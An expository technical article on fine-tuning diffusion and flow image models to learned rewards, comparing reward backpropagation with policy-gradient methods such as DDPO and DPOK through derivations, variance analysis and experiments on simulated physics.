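# Reward backpropagation and policy gradients for fine-tuning generative models: sample efficiency and its costs

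## The setup for tuning a generative model to a reward

A generative model is a neural network that produces new samples, such as images, video or molecules, that resemble its training data. This resemblance is often not enough, because a text-to-image model pretrained on pictures from the web will reproduce the dull ones along with the good ones, and a model pretrained on known proteins is not especially likely to produce stable ones. Reward fine-tuning continues the model's training so that its samples score higher on a chosen measure, called the reward. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives examples from biology and chemistry, where the reward can be the translation efficiency of an RNA sequence or the docking score of a molecule. For images, the reward is usually a prediction of what people will like.

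Simpler ways to get high-scoring samples are to draw many and keep the best, or to train the model to accept a target score as an extra input. Uehara and colleagues argue that both work poorly when high rewards are rare. Filtering discards nearly every draw if the pretrained model seldom produces a good sample, and conditioning on a high score is unreliable when the model has seen few or no training examples with such scores. Fine-tuning the weights to increase the reward can make high-scoring samples common.

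Two families of methods change a model's weights. Reward backpropagation differentiates the reward with respect to the generated sample and carries that derivative back through the model. Policy-gradient methods treat the reward as a black box and make samples that scored well more probable. Most of the evidence comparing them comes from diffusion and flow image models.

### From noise to sample

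A diffusion model builds a sample in many small steps. Sampling starts from x(T), an array of pure Gaussian noise, and ends with the finished sample x(0). At each step the network takes the partly noised sample and the text prompt and computes a mean, to which the sampler adds fresh noise:

x(t−1) = μ(x(t), t; θ) + σ(t) · ε, with ε drawn from a standard Gaussian.

Here θ is the network's weights and σ(t) is a noise level the designer fixes in advance. Noise is high in the early steps, near t = T, and low in the late ones. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) used 50 steps per image, a typical number.

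Pretraining adds a known amount of noise to a training image and teaches the network to predict that noise. At any point in the chain, subtracting the predicted noise and rescaling gives an estimate of the finished sample, called the one-step clean estimate. At high-noise steps this estimate is blurry because it approximates the average of all the images that could still come out.

Stable Diffusion, the open model used in many of the experiments, runs the chain on a compressed array rather than on pixels. A separate decoder network then turns x(0) into an image, so backpropagation from the reward has to go through the decoder before it reaches the sampling steps.

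Flow models also generate data from noise. Pretraining mixes a noise array with a data sample, usually along a straight line between them, and the network learns the velocity that leads from the noise to the data. Sampling starts from noise and follows that velocity by solving an ordinary differential equation, without adding more noise.

*Adjoint Matching* (Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues, 2024) writes both kinds of model as one process with a free choice of noise level σ(t). A term in the update compensates for the injected noise, so the distribution of partly noised samples at each moment does not depend on σ(t). This is exact in continuous time with a perfectly trained model, and approximate with a finite number of steps. Setting σ(t) to zero gives a deterministic sampler, in which noise enters only at the start and the starting array x(T) determines the final image x(0). Any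 positive σ(t) gives a stochastic sampler, in which noise enters at every step and the same x(T) can lead to many different images.

A practitioner can therefore switch between the two kinds of sampler without retraining the model. The choice matters for tuning because the usual policy-gradient methods need each step to have a probability density, which only a stochastic sampler provides. Reward backpropagation works with either kind.

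Tuning can also train only a small number of weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each pretrained weight matrix W and adds a product of two much thinner matrices, BA, so that a layer computes Wx + BAx. Training changes only A and B, which saves a great deal of memory. Scaling BA up or down after training moves the model along a line between its pretrained and tuned versions.

### The rewards that recur

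A reward takes a sample, usually with its prompt, and returns a number. Each evaluation is called a reward query, and the number of queries is a common measure of the resources tuning requires. Three widely used rewards are reward models, which are networks trained on human judgements. All three build on CLIP, a network that maps images and texts into a shared space where matching pairs lie close together.

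The oldest is the LAION aesthetic predictor, which rates an image on a scale from 1 to 10. It is a small network on top of CLIP's image features, trained on human ratings of photographs and generated images. It was also used to filter Stable Diffusion's training data. *ReNO* (2024) points out that the predictor does not take the prompt as input, so an attractive picture of a dog scores just as well when the prompt asked for a cat.

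PickScore does use the prompt. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, built a web application in which users wrote a prompt, saw two images and chose the better one or declared a tie; a new image then replaced the rejected one. From this they took 583,747 comparisons by 4,375 users and fine-tuned a large version of CLIP on them. The score s is the inner product of the text vector and the image vector, times a learned constant. Training turns the scores of the two images into a predicted probability that the user prefers image 1,

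exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂)),

and moves that prediction towards the user's actual choice. Only the difference between the two scores enters the formula. PickScore therefore ranks images for the same prompt, and a score taken alone has no natural unit.

Human Preference Score v2 (HPSv2) has the same architecture and nearly the same training loss, but was trained on different data. For *Human Preference Score v2*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) paid 57 people to rank images and obtained 798,090 pairwise choices over 433,760 images. The images came from nine generative models and a collection of real photographs. Wu and colleagues also used ChatGPT to remove stock style words, such as the names of popular artists, from the prompts because they considered these words a source of bias.

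The table shows how accurately these models predict human choices on the two projects' test sets, with untuned CLIP and a single human judge for comparison. The figures come from Kirstain and colleagues and Wu and colleagues, except the one for HPSv2 on Pick-a-Pic, which comes from *Alignment of Diffusion Models*, a survey by Liu, Shao and colleagues (2024).

| Scorer | Pick-a-Pic test set | HPSv2 test set |
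|---|---|---|
| CLIP before tuning | 60.8% | 65.1% |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 56.8% | 76.8% |
| PickScore | 70.5% | 79.8% |
| HPSv2 | 67.4% | 83.3% |
| One human judge | 68.0% | 78.1% |

Each preference model does best on its own data. The human figure for Pick-a-Pic should be read with caution, because the judges were friends and colleagues of the researchers and did not know what the original user had in mind. On Pick-a-Pic, the aesthetic predictor scores 56.8%, the same as random guessing, which scores above 50% because of how the metric counts ties. On the HPSv2 set, the predictor comes close to a human, probably because that set mixes strong generators with weak ones, so many pairs can be judged on looks alone. Annotators agreed 93.1% of the time when comparing Stable Diffusion 2.0 with the older model GLIDE, but only 65.2% when comparing it with its predecessor.

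A learned reward gets many comparisons wrong even before anyone optimises against it. Researchers therefore often tune on one reward, the proxy reward, and check the result on another, the held-out reward. This is a sensible precaution, but PickScore and HPSv2 both started from the same kind of CLIP network and may well share some of its weaknesses. Newer models such as *HPSv3* (2025) exist, but researchers still use the older data. For example, *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) fits separate rewards to 631 users of Pick-a-Pic.

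*GenEval* (Ghosh, 2023) is a benchmark of 553 prompts in six categories that make checkable demands, such as two named objects, a given count, a colour or a relative position. An object detector finds the objects in the generated image, and simple rules determine whether the image meets the prompt. The result can serve as a reward for tuning, but it gives no useful derivative, because a tiny change to the pixels almost never changes a count from three to four. The learned scores are differentiable because they are smooth networks that map pixels to a number.

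### The two objectives

The plain objective is the expected reward. Write p_θ for the distribution of the model's finished samples. Tuning then looks for weights that maximise

E[ r(x) ], with x drawn from p_θ.

This formula does not include the pretrained model, which is just the starting point for training. A model that produced only the highest-scoring image for each prompt would be optimal, and in practice models do sometimes collapse to a few outputs.

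The usual correction is to charge for distance from the pretrained distribution, p_pre. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence KL(q‖p_pre) is the average of log(q(x)/p_pre(x)) over samples from q; it is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. With a penalty of strength α, the objective for a candidate distribution q becomes

E_q[ r(x) ] − α · KL(q‖p_pre).

One can write down its exact optimum. Let p_tilt(x) = p_pre(x) · exp(r(x)/α) / Z, where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Then:

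E_q[r] − α · KL(q‖p_pre) = −α · E_q[ log q(x) − log( p_pre(x) · exp(r(x)/α) ) ]

= −α · E_q[ log q(x) − log p_tilt(x) ] + α · log Z

= −α · KL(q‖p_tilt) + α · log Z.

The last term does not depend on q, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero when q equals p_tilt. The optimum is therefore the tilted distribution, which is the pretrained distribution reweighted by exp(reward/α).

A smaller α gives a stronger tilt. If one image's reward is one point higher than another's, tuning multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 2.7 at α = 1 and by about 22,000 at α = 0.1. Images with equal rewards keep their original ratio at any α, so the tilted distribution retains variety among equally good samples. Nothing in the plain objective preserves that variety.

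Methods penalise the divergence at each denoising step because directly evaluating the divergence between two distributions of finished images is not feasible. When the tuned and pretrained steps have the same noise level, their divergence is the squared distance between their means, divided by 2σ(t)². The sum over all steps is an upper bound on the divergence between the distributions of finished images.

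### The value function

The reward applies to the finished sample, but the model acts one step at a time. To know how the ideal model would act halfway through the chain, one needs to know what a partly noised sample is worth. The value function gives this:

v(x(t)) = α · log E[ exp(r(x(0))/α) | x(t) ],

where the expectation runs over all the ways in which the pretrained model could finish x(t). Suppose that a half-denoised image has two equally likely endings, with rewards 5 and 7. At α = 10 its value is 6.05, close to the plain average. At α = 1 it is 6.43, and at α = 0.1 it is 6.93, close to the better of the two. With a weak penalty the ideal model can steer towards the good ending, so the bad one hardly matters.

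The ideal model multiplies the pretrained probability of each possible next step by exp(v/α) and then normalises. Over a small step the value function is nearly a straight slope, and multiplying a Gaussian by the exponential of a straight slope leaves a Gaussian of the same width with a shifted centre. The result is

μ_ideal(x(t)) ≈ μ_pre(x(t)) + (σ(t)²/α) · ∇v(x(t)).

An ideal tuned model adds the suitably scaled gradient of the value function to each denoising step. Uehara and colleagues call the derivation heuristic and refer to a rigorous version in continuous time.

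Reaching the tilted distribution exactly would also require changing the distribution of the starting noise, but in practice samplers keep drawing x(T) from the same Gaussian. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues show that, with this starting distribution fixed, the optimum reweights each pair of start x(T) and finished sample x(0) by exp((r(x(0)) − v(x(T)))/α). A starting array that leads only to low-reward samples therefore keeps its full share of the output. In a deterministic sampler, every start leads to exactly one finished sample, so the two terms cancel and the optimum is the pretrained model unchanged. Their remedy is to tune with enough injected noise that the finished sample no longer depends on where it started.

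The value function is unknown, and estimating it from its definition requires many completed samples for every partly noised one. Approximating it with the reward of the one-step clean estimate takes less computation, but drawing more samples does not reduce the error of that approximation. The value equals the reward, and its gradient equals the reward gradient, only at the end of the chain.

Policy gradients and reward backpropagation use different information from the reward model. A reward query returns one number. If the reward model is differentiable, a backward pass through it also returns the gradient of the reward, which has one entry for every coordinate of the sample, or 786,432 entries for a 512 by 512 colour image. Clark and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning discards useful information when it ignores this gradient. But the gradient is that of the reward model, and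 it may point in a different direction from people's actual preferences. What does tuning gain and lose by using the full gradient instead of the single number?

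## Two ways to estimate the same gradient

Fine-tuning follows the gradient of the expected reward. This gradient has no closed form for a real generator, so every method estimates it from a limited number of samples. Reward backpropagation and policy gradients use different estimators, and a single step of a stochastic sampler is enough to show how they differ.

The step is x = θ + σε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise and both θ and ε have d coordinates. In this section, θ is the mean of the step, whereas earlier it was the network's weights. The expected reward is J(θ) = E[ r(θ + σε) ], and both methods estimate its gradient, ∇J(θ).

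### The two derivations

The pathwise estimator holds the noise fixed. For a given ε, a small change in θ moves x by the same amount, so the reward changes at the rate ∇r(x). The distribution of ε does not depend on θ, which lets the derivative pass inside the average:

∇J(θ) = E[ ∇r(θ + σε) ].

In practice one draws ε, computes x and evaluates the reward gradient there.

The policy-gradient estimator holds the sample fixed and differentiates its probability instead. Let p_θ(x) be the density of x. Then J(θ) is the integral of r(x) · p_θ(x), and only the density depends on θ. Since ∇p = p · ∇log p,

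∇J(θ) = ∫ r(x) · p_θ(x) · ∇log p_θ(x) dx = E[ r(x) · ∇log p_θ(x) ].

For the Gaussian step, ∇log p_θ(x) is (x − θ)/σ², which equals ε/σ. The estimate from one sample is therefore r(x) · ε/σ, where ε is the noise that produced the sample and r(x) is its reward. Over many samples, the mean moves in the direction of noise that led to higher rewards. The formula contains no derivative of the reward, so r can be any black-box function.

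Because ε averages to zero, subtracting a constant b, called the baseline, from the reward leaves the expectation of the gradient estimate unchanged, and it can greatly reduce the noise. If the reward is 100 everywhere, the true gradient is zero, but without a baseline each estimate is 100 · ε/σ. With b = 100, each estimate is zero. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues, 2019), a survey of such estimators, shows that the expectation is a covariance between the reward and ∇log p_θ(x), so the reward's overall level doesn't affect it.

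The two formulas look unrelated, but integration by parts turns one into the other. In one dimension, let φ be the standard Gaussian density, which satisfies φ′(ε) = −ε · φ(ε). Then:

E[ r(x) · ε/σ ] = (1/σ) ∫ r(θ + σε) · ε · φ(ε) dε

= −(1/σ) ∫ r(θ + σε) · φ′(ε) dε

= ∫ r′(θ + σε) · φ(ε) dε = E[ r′(x) ].

The boundary terms vanish because the Gaussian density falls faster than any ordinary reward grows. In d dimensions, the same argument applies to each coordinate. With enough samples, both estimators therefore update the model in the same direction, even when the reward model is wrong.

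The two estimators differ in variance. For r(x) = x² with θ = σ = 1, the true gradient is 2. The pathwise estimate, 2x, has a variance of 4. The policy-gradient estimate, x² · ε, has a variance of 30, or 18 with the average reward as the baseline.

*Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) sets out when each formula is valid. The policy-gradient formula needs a density that varies continuously with θ, but the reward may be discontinuous and the sample may be discrete. The pathwise formula needs a reward that varies continuously with θ and has a derivative almost everywhere, so the reward can be a network of piecewise linear units. Schulman and colleagues also point out that the pathwise estimator becomes the ordinary gradient ∇r(θ) as σ shrinks to zero. The policy-gradient formula divides by σ and is undefined at σ = 0, so only reward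 backpropagation works with a deterministic sampler.

Both estimators are older than deep learning, and several fields discovered them independently. Mohamed and colleagues trace the policy-gradient estimator to the 1960s, when one of its first uses was designing stable nuclear reactors. It is also called the likelihood-ratio estimator, REINFORCE or the score-function estimator. The pathwise estimator dates from 1983, when it was called infinitesimal perturbation analysis. Machine learning researchers often call it the reparameterisation trick.

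The "score" in "score-function estimator" is different from the score in work on diffusion models. In statistics, the score function is ∇_θ log p_θ(x), the derivative with respect to the parameters θ. In work on diffusion models, the score is the derivative of log p(x) with respect to the sample x, and a network that predicts the noise in an image estimates it up to a known scale. For the Gaussian step, the two differ only in sign because the density depends only on x − θ. For a whole network, the statistical score has one entry per weight, while the diffusion score has one entry per coordinate of the sample.

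### A linear reward in many dimensions

The gap between the estimators grows with the dimension of each sample. The clearest case is a linear reward, r(x) = a · x, where a is a fixed vector of d numbers. The true gradient is a, and the pathwise estimate equals a whatever the noise, so its variance is zero and one sample is enough.

For the policy-gradient estimate, the ideal baseline is the average reward, a · θ. Subtracting it leaves

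(a · x − a · θ) · ε/σ = (a · ε) ε.

The noise level σ has cancelled. The average of this vector is a, as it should be. To find its scatter, rotate the axes so that a points along the first one. Then a · ε = |a| ε₁, and the mean squared length of the estimate is

|a|² · E[ ε₁² · (ε₁² + ε₂² + … + ε_d²) ] = |a|² · (3 + (d − 1)) = |a|² (d + 2),

because ε₁⁴ averages 3 and each of the other products averages 1. Subtracting the squared length of the true gradient, |a|², gives a total variance of |a|²(d + 1).

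Averaging N samples divides this variance by N, so noise and signal are equal when N = d + 1. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed array of 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 numbers, so the policy-gradient estimator needs about 16,000 samples to reach that point. Even then, the estimate points about 45 degrees away from the true gradient. An estimate from one sample is almost perpendicular to the true gradient, with a typical cosine of 1/128.

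Splitting the samples into many small updates does not reduce the total number needed. If the model takes a small step after every sample, the useful part of the movement grows in proportion to the number of steps, and the random part grows with the square root of that number. The useful part still becomes as large as the random part only after about d + 1 samples.

*Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Onoda, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) derives the same result for a vector a of all ones and confirms it by simulation. With 128 dimensions and 1,000 samples per estimate, the typical error in each coordinate was 36% of the true value, which matches the formula.

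This example favors the pathwise estimator, partly because the reward is linear. A curved reward has a gradient that changes from sample to sample, so the pathwise estimate has some variance too, as with x² above. The example also has only one step, whereas a real sampler takes about 50, and the derivative can grow as it passes through them.

The example also lets θ move freely in every coordinate. In a real model, the same weights determine all the coordinates together, at every step and for every prompt, and tuning needs the gradient with respect to those weights. Suppose the weights can shift the mean only along k perpendicular directions, and a lies within their span. Repeating the calculation gives a variance of |a|²(k + 1), so k takes the place of d. With 100 directions, about 100 samples would be enough. If only part of a lies within the span, the signal shrinks while most of the noise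 remains, and the number of samples rises again. The figure of 16,000 therefore illustrates how the estimator scales, but it is not a forecast for any particular tuning run.

### One number or d numbers

The general reason for the gap is that a reward query returns one number, while a backward pass returns d derivatives, one per coordinate. The single number does not show which coordinates made the sample good. Backpropagation computes all d derivatives in one sweep through the network, which takes a small multiple of the computation needed for the forward pass. Mohamed and colleagues accordingly give both estimators the same order of computation per sample. To obtain the same derivatives from queries alone, one would have to change each coordinate in turn, which takes d + 1 queries, including one for the starting point.

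Theory supports the pattern, although published growth rates can look inconsistent. Schulman and colleagues write that the variance of the policy-gradient estimator often grows linearly with the dimension of the sampled variables. Mohamed and colleagues find quadratic growth when the reward is a sum of d terms. The linear example reconciles them. If a consists of ones, then |a|² = d and the total variance is d(d + 1), which grows quadratically. The squared signal is also d, so the variance relative to it is d + 1, which grows linearly.

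Mohamed and colleagues cite a bound on the pathwise estimator's variance that does not depend on the dimension. The variance is at most L², where L is the reward's Lipschitz constant, or steepest slope. No reward gradient is longer than L, so the gradients' standard deviation cannot exceed L.

These results describe particular estimators, but *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* (Duchi, Jordan and colleagues, 2013) shows that no black-box method can escape the problem in the worst case. The paper studies convex problems, which have bowl-shaped objectives without separate local optima, and assumes that each observation includes some randomness. Its main method evaluates the objective at a point and at a randomly displaced neighbour, then multiplies the difference by the displacement. This is the policy-gradient estimator for the Gaussian step, with the reward of the noise-free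 sample as the baseline, so the paper's results are directly relevant to it.

The table gives the number of iterations needed to come within δ of the best possible value, ignoring constant factors. The last column compares each case with full gradients for a 16,384-dimensional problem.

| What each iteration observes | Iterations needed | Multiple at d = 16,384 |
|---|---|---|
| The full gradient | 1/δ² | 1 |
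| m values, with m between 2 and d | d/(mδ²) | 16,384/m |
| Two values | d/δ² | about 16,000 |
| One noisy value | d²/δ² | about 268 million |

Taking more values per iteration reduces the number of iterations but not the total number of queries, which stays near d/δ². Duchi and colleagues prove matching lower bounds, so no algorithm restricted to two values per iteration can do better by more than a constant factor. Their proofs use linear functions, so the linear example is among the hard cases. The large penalty for using single noisy values does not apply to linear functions, where one value per iteration does about as well as two.

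We can't infer how hard a typical problem is from a lower bound for the worst problem in its class. *DPZero* (2023), a paper on tuning language models without backpropagation, states that black-box methods need steps d times smaller, where d is the number of parameters being tuned, and therefore take d times as long. It adds that this is inevitable unless the problem has extra structure to exploit.

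Pretrained networks may well have such structure. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (2023) tuned models with billions of parameters by perturbing the weights and comparing losses, without a backward pass. If d in the theory were the number of weights, this should have been far too slow to work. The paper explains the result by assuming that the loss curves appreciably in only a few directions, and proves that under this assumption the slowdown depends on the number of those directions rather than the number of weights. It cites earlier work in which fine-tuning succeeded within a space of fewer than 200 parameters. The assumption remains unverified for large models because measuring their curvature takes too much computation.

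Later work supports this. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) applied black-box search to all the weights of language models with billions of parameters, which earlier researchers had assumed would take far too many samples. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) found that methods using two queries per update can fine-tune a model, but that pretraining one requires large populations of perturbed copies. Fine-tuning seems to be easier because the model has already learned most of what it needs, and the remaining changes to its weights may lie in few directions.

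All of this evidence comes from language models and perturbations of the weights, whereas policy-gradient tuning of an image model perturbs the samples. Still, the same reasoning applies to the k directions of the linear example. The dimension argument is a good reason to expect reward gradients to need fewer queries, but the saving is probably smaller than the full dimension of a sample suggests.

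### When the pathwise estimator is worse

The pathwise bound depends on the steepest slope of the reward, which can be very large. Mohamed and colleagues illustrate this with r(x) = cos(kx), which oscillates faster as k grows. With θ = σ = 1 and k = 5, the noise averages out the oscillations, so the true gradient is practically zero. The pathwise estimate uses the slope of the reward at the sampled point, and its variance is about 12.5. The policy-gradient estimate uses only the reward's value there, which never exceeds 1, and its variance is about 0.5.

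A long chain of steps can have the same effect even if each step is gentle, because the chain's derivative is the product of the steps' derivatives. If every step enlarges a small difference by a factor of 1.2, 50 steps enlarge it about 9,000 times. In a chaotic system, where tiny differences at the start lead to very different endings, the derivatives of individual runs become enormous, while the gradient of the average over runs can stay moderate. Gradients can also explode in diffusion samplers.

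Discontinuous rewards cause a more serious problem. Let the reward be 1 when x is at least zero and 0 otherwise, with θ = 0 and σ = 1. Half of the samples succeed, and raising θ would increase that fraction, so the true gradient is positive, about 0.4. But the step function is flat on both sides of the jump, so the reward gradient is zero for practically every sample, and the pathwise estimate is zero however many samples one draws. The integration by parts above fails here because it misses the contribution of the jump. The policy-gradient estimate, which compares successes with failures, still averages about 0.4.

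This error is hard to detect because all the pathwise estimates are identical. Their measured variance is zero, which would normally suggest a very reliable estimate.

Replacing the jump with a steep ramp restores the equality in theory but often not in practice. Suppose the reward climbs from 0 to 1 over a width of 0.001. The slope on the ramp is 1,000, and about one sample in 2,500 lands there. The expected slope is correct, but 96% of batches of 100 samples contain only zero slopes. Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022) call this empirical bias in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* The estimator is unbiased in principle, but the estimate from a batch of realistic size usually looks precise and is wrong.

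### Experiments with simulated physics

Suh and colleagues studied robotics, where contact between objects produces these jumps and steep slopes. Some physics simulators can differentiate a simulation's outcome with respect to a robot's actions, much as one can differentiate a reward model with respect to an image. Suh and colleagues compared pathwise and policy-gradient estimates on several small tasks, adding noise to the actions for both so that neither estimator had an advantage from randomness alone.

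One task is to throw a ball as far as possible past a wall. The pathwise method stalled in a flat region of the objective, while the policy-gradient method found the best throw. Another task is to hit a pivoting bar with a ball so that it transfers as much angular momentum as possible. The best aim is close to the point where the ball misses the bar. The pathwise method passed this point and could not recover, because the gradient there contained no information about where the bar was. The policy-gradient method stopped short of it because some of its noisy samples had already missed. In both tasks, the choice of estimator changed which solution the optimiser reached, not only how quickly it got there.

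A pushing task isolates the effect of steepness. One block pushes another towards a goal over 200 time steps, and a simulated spring represents the contact between them. The pathwise method did better with a soft spring, but the policy-gradient method did better when the spring was 100 times stiffer. On a double pendulum, a standard example of chaos, the variance of the pathwise estimate came to exceed that of the policy-gradient estimate as the simulation grew longer.

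Suh and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the variance of the policy-gradient estimate over a chain of steps. The bound grows with the number of steps times the number of noise coordinates per step. For 50 steps on Stable Diffusion's compressed array, that product is 819,200, which shows why the estimate can be so noisy in image generation. The bound does not depend on how steep the system is, so a steep system cannot make the variance grow without limit.

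Their remedy is to mix the two estimates. They call it the α-order estimator; since α already denotes the KL penalty here, let w be the weight on the pathwise estimate:

mixed estimate = w · (pathwise) + (1 − w) · (policy gradient).

If both estimates were trustworthy, the weight with the lowest variance would be w = V₀/(V₀ + V₁), where V₀ is the measured variance of the policy-gradient estimate and V₁ that of the pathwise estimate. This rule, called inverse-variance weighting, fails badly at a jump, where V₁ is zero and the rule puts full trust in the wrong estimate. Suh and colleagues therefore add a safety check. They measure the distance B between the two estimates and require that

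c + w · B ≤ γ,

where c is a margin for the sampling error of the policy-gradient estimate and γ is the error the user will tolerate. If the usual weight violates this condition, the method lowers w to (γ − c)/B. If c alone exceeds γ, it uses the policy gradient only. In their experiments the mixed estimator avoided the failures of the pathwise method. On the friction task and on a simplified game of tennis it also converged slightly faster than the policy gradient.

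Onoda and colleagues reran these tasks four years later and found the safety check fragile. The check relies on the policy-gradient estimate, so it has the same problem with dimension. In the linear example, it needs about (d + 1)/2 times as many samples as the test they propose to reach the same relative precision. With only 10 samples in the ball-and-wall task, the method of Suh and colleagues relied almost entirely on the policy gradient, even though the pathwise estimate's low variance is most useful when samples are few. The tolerance γ also had to vary between tasks, from 0.005 to 100 million.

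Their replacement test compares how much the reward varies with how much its gradient varies. If rewards differ widely across samples while the measured gradients are too small and too uniform to account for it, there is probably a jump between the samples. Apart from an allowance for sampling error, the method trusts inverse-variance weighting only if

V₁ ≥ 2(1 − s) · Var[r]/σ² − 2 · |average reward gradient|²,

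where V₁ is now the variance of the individual reward gradients and s is a tolerance that Onoda and colleagues set to 0.3 throughout. A linear reward passes, because its large average gradient makes the right-hand side negative. The step function fails. Its rewards have a variance of 0.25, which makes the right-hand side 0.35, while its gradients are all zero. The method then uses the policy gradient alone.

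With this single setting, the test matched or improved on the older method across the original tasks, and varying s between 0.1 and 0.9 made almost no difference. The reruns confirmed that jumps can make both the pathwise method and plain inverse-variance weighting fail, since both stalled on the friction and tennis tasks. On the stiff version of the pushing task, both safety checks gave weights close to those of plain inverse-variance weighting, so the problem there was ordinary variance rather than the bias Onoda and colleagues had expected.

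They then tested three standard simulated robots: a pole balanced on a cart, a four-legged "ant" and a one-legged hopper. They made contacts 10 times stiffer than in earlier work for the ant and 50 times stiffer for the hopper. Neither pure estimator was consistently good. The policy gradient lagged on the cart, both did poorly on the ant, and the policy gradient beat the pathwise method on the hopper. Inverse-variance weighting worked on all three, and adding the safety check of Suh and colleagues did not improve it, even after tuning. A version that computes a separate weight for each time step and each action did best on the ant and the hopper.

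Onoda and colleagues conclude that variance rather than bias is usually the main obstacle in practice. Three robots are a narrow basis for this conclusion, and they did not run their own jump detector on them, so the evidence that bias hardly matters there is indirect. Their result suggests that jumps are less common in standard robot tasks than the small examples imply, which is compatible with the original finding that jumps can ruin a pathwise estimate.

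The distinction also applies to generative models. Learned rewards such as PickScore do not cause the bias that a step function does, but steep slopes and long chains can still increase the variance of the gradients. A rule-based reward such as GenEval's object count does cause the full bias.

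## Policy-gradient fine-tuning of diffusion and flow models

The policy-gradient estimator requires the gradient of a sample's log-probability. A diffusion model does not provide this for a finished image, because the image's probability is an integral over all the chains of partly noised samples that could end in it. Each denoising step, however, samples from a Gaussian with a known mean and variance, so its log-probability can be computed directly. Policy-gradient methods for diffusion models therefore raise the probability of the steps that led to a good image.

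### Denoising as a decision process

Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, and Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*, developed this idea independently at about the same time. Both describe sampling as a Markov decision process, the standard form of a reinforcement learning problem. For a diffusion model, its parts are:

- **State:** the prompt c, the step number t and the partly noised sample x(t).
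- **Action:** the next sample, x(t−1).
- **Policy:** the model's Gaussian for that step, p_θ(x(t−1) | x(t), c), where θ again stands for the network's weights.
- **Reward:** r(x(0), c) after the last step, and zero before it.

The next state is the sample the model has just drawn, whereas for a robot or a game player it also depends on an outside environment.

The probability of a whole chain is the product of its step probabilities, times the fixed density of the starting noise. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the estimator becomes

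∇J(θ) = E[ r(x(0), c) · Σ_t ∇log p_θ(x(t−1) | x(t), c) ].

As in the single-step case, the gradient of each log-probability with respect to the step's mean is ε(t)/σ(t). Backpropagation through one call of the network converts this into a gradient for the weights.

### DDPO

Black and colleagues call their method denoising diffusion policy optimisation (DDPO). One round of training goes as follows:

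1. **Sample.** The model generates 256 images with a 50-step stochastic sampler, and the program keeps every partly noised sample.
2. **Score.** The reward function assigns each finished image a number.
3. **Normalise.** The program subtracts a running average of the rewards for the same prompt and divides by their running standard deviation. The average serves as the baseline.
4. **Update.** The normalised reward multiplies the log-probability gradients of all 50 steps, and the optimiser changes the weights.

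DDPO has two variants. The score-function variant makes one update from all 256 images and then discards them, because the formula holds only for samples from the current weights. The importance-sampling variant makes four updates, each on 64 images. After the first update the weights no longer match those that generated the images, so this variant multiplies each step's term by the ratio

ρ(t) = p_θ(x(t−1) | x(t), c) / p_old(x(t−1) | x(t), c),

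where p_old uses the weights from sampling time. The ratio accounts for the change in that one step's probability, but not for changes in the rest of the chain, so the correction is accurate only while the weights have barely moved.

Clipping keeps them close. Write A for the normalised reward. DDPO borrows the objective of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, and maximises

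min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − κ, 1 + κ) · A ),

where the clip function limits ρ to the range between 1 − κ and 1 + κ. Suppose A is positive and the step has already become more probable by a factor of more than 1 + κ. The objective is then flat, and the image has no further influence on that step in this round. Black and colleagues needed a very small κ of 0.0001. Their importance-sampling variant did slightly better than the other, probably because it makes more updates per round.

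"Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning" uses a policy-gradient method, DDPO, to tune Stable Diffusion on several rewards, including the image's file size after JPEG compression. For another, the vision-language model LLaVA described each image, and a text-similarity measure compared the description with the prompt. DDPO achieved higher rewards than reward-weighted regression, which repeats the pretraining procedure on the model's own samples and gives high-scoring ones more weight. The pretraining loss is only a bound on an image's log-probability, so weighting it by reward only approximately optimises the expected reward.

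The pretrained model never succeeded on some prompts, such as "a dolphin riding a bike". Black and colleagues point out that training on such a prompt alone would probably achieve nothing, because there would be no successes to reinforce. Performance on the dolphin prompt improved because the model also trained on other animals and activities.

### The KL term in DPOK

DPOK adds a KL penalty to the policy gradient. With α as its strength, the objective is

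E[ r(x(0), c) ] − α · Σ_t E[ KL( p_θ(· | x(t), c) ‖ p_pre(· | x(t), c) ) ].

DPOK uses the step-by-step penalty described earlier, which is differentiable even when the reward is not. It uses the policy-gradient formula for the reward and differentiates the penalty directly at the partly noised samples the model has visited.

Fan and colleagues omit part of the exact gradient to make training more efficient. Updating the weights at an early step also changes which samples the model visits later, where the divergence may be larger or smaller, and their gradient leaves out this effect.

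DPOK tested its penalty on the prompt "A green colored rabbit", using ImageReward, a reward model trained on human judgements, as the reward. Without the penalty, some images had over-saturated colours and unnatural shapes. With it, images scored high on both ImageReward and the aesthetic score. Black and colleagues obtained higher scores than DPOK on its four main test prompts without any penalty, but they also used different training settings and one model for all four prompts, so their comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalty.

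### Adding noise to a flow model

The method doesn't work with the deterministic sampler that flow models normally use. The next sample is a fixed function of the current one, so all the probability is on a single point. After even a tiny change in the weights, the recorded next sample would have probability zero, making both the log-probability gradient and the ratio ρ unusable. The density of a finished sample can be computed by tracking how the flow stretches and compresses space, but this takes a lot of computation. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (Nahim, Khan and Ju, 2026) describes much of the work on training flow models with reinforcement learning as a search for practical ways around this problem.

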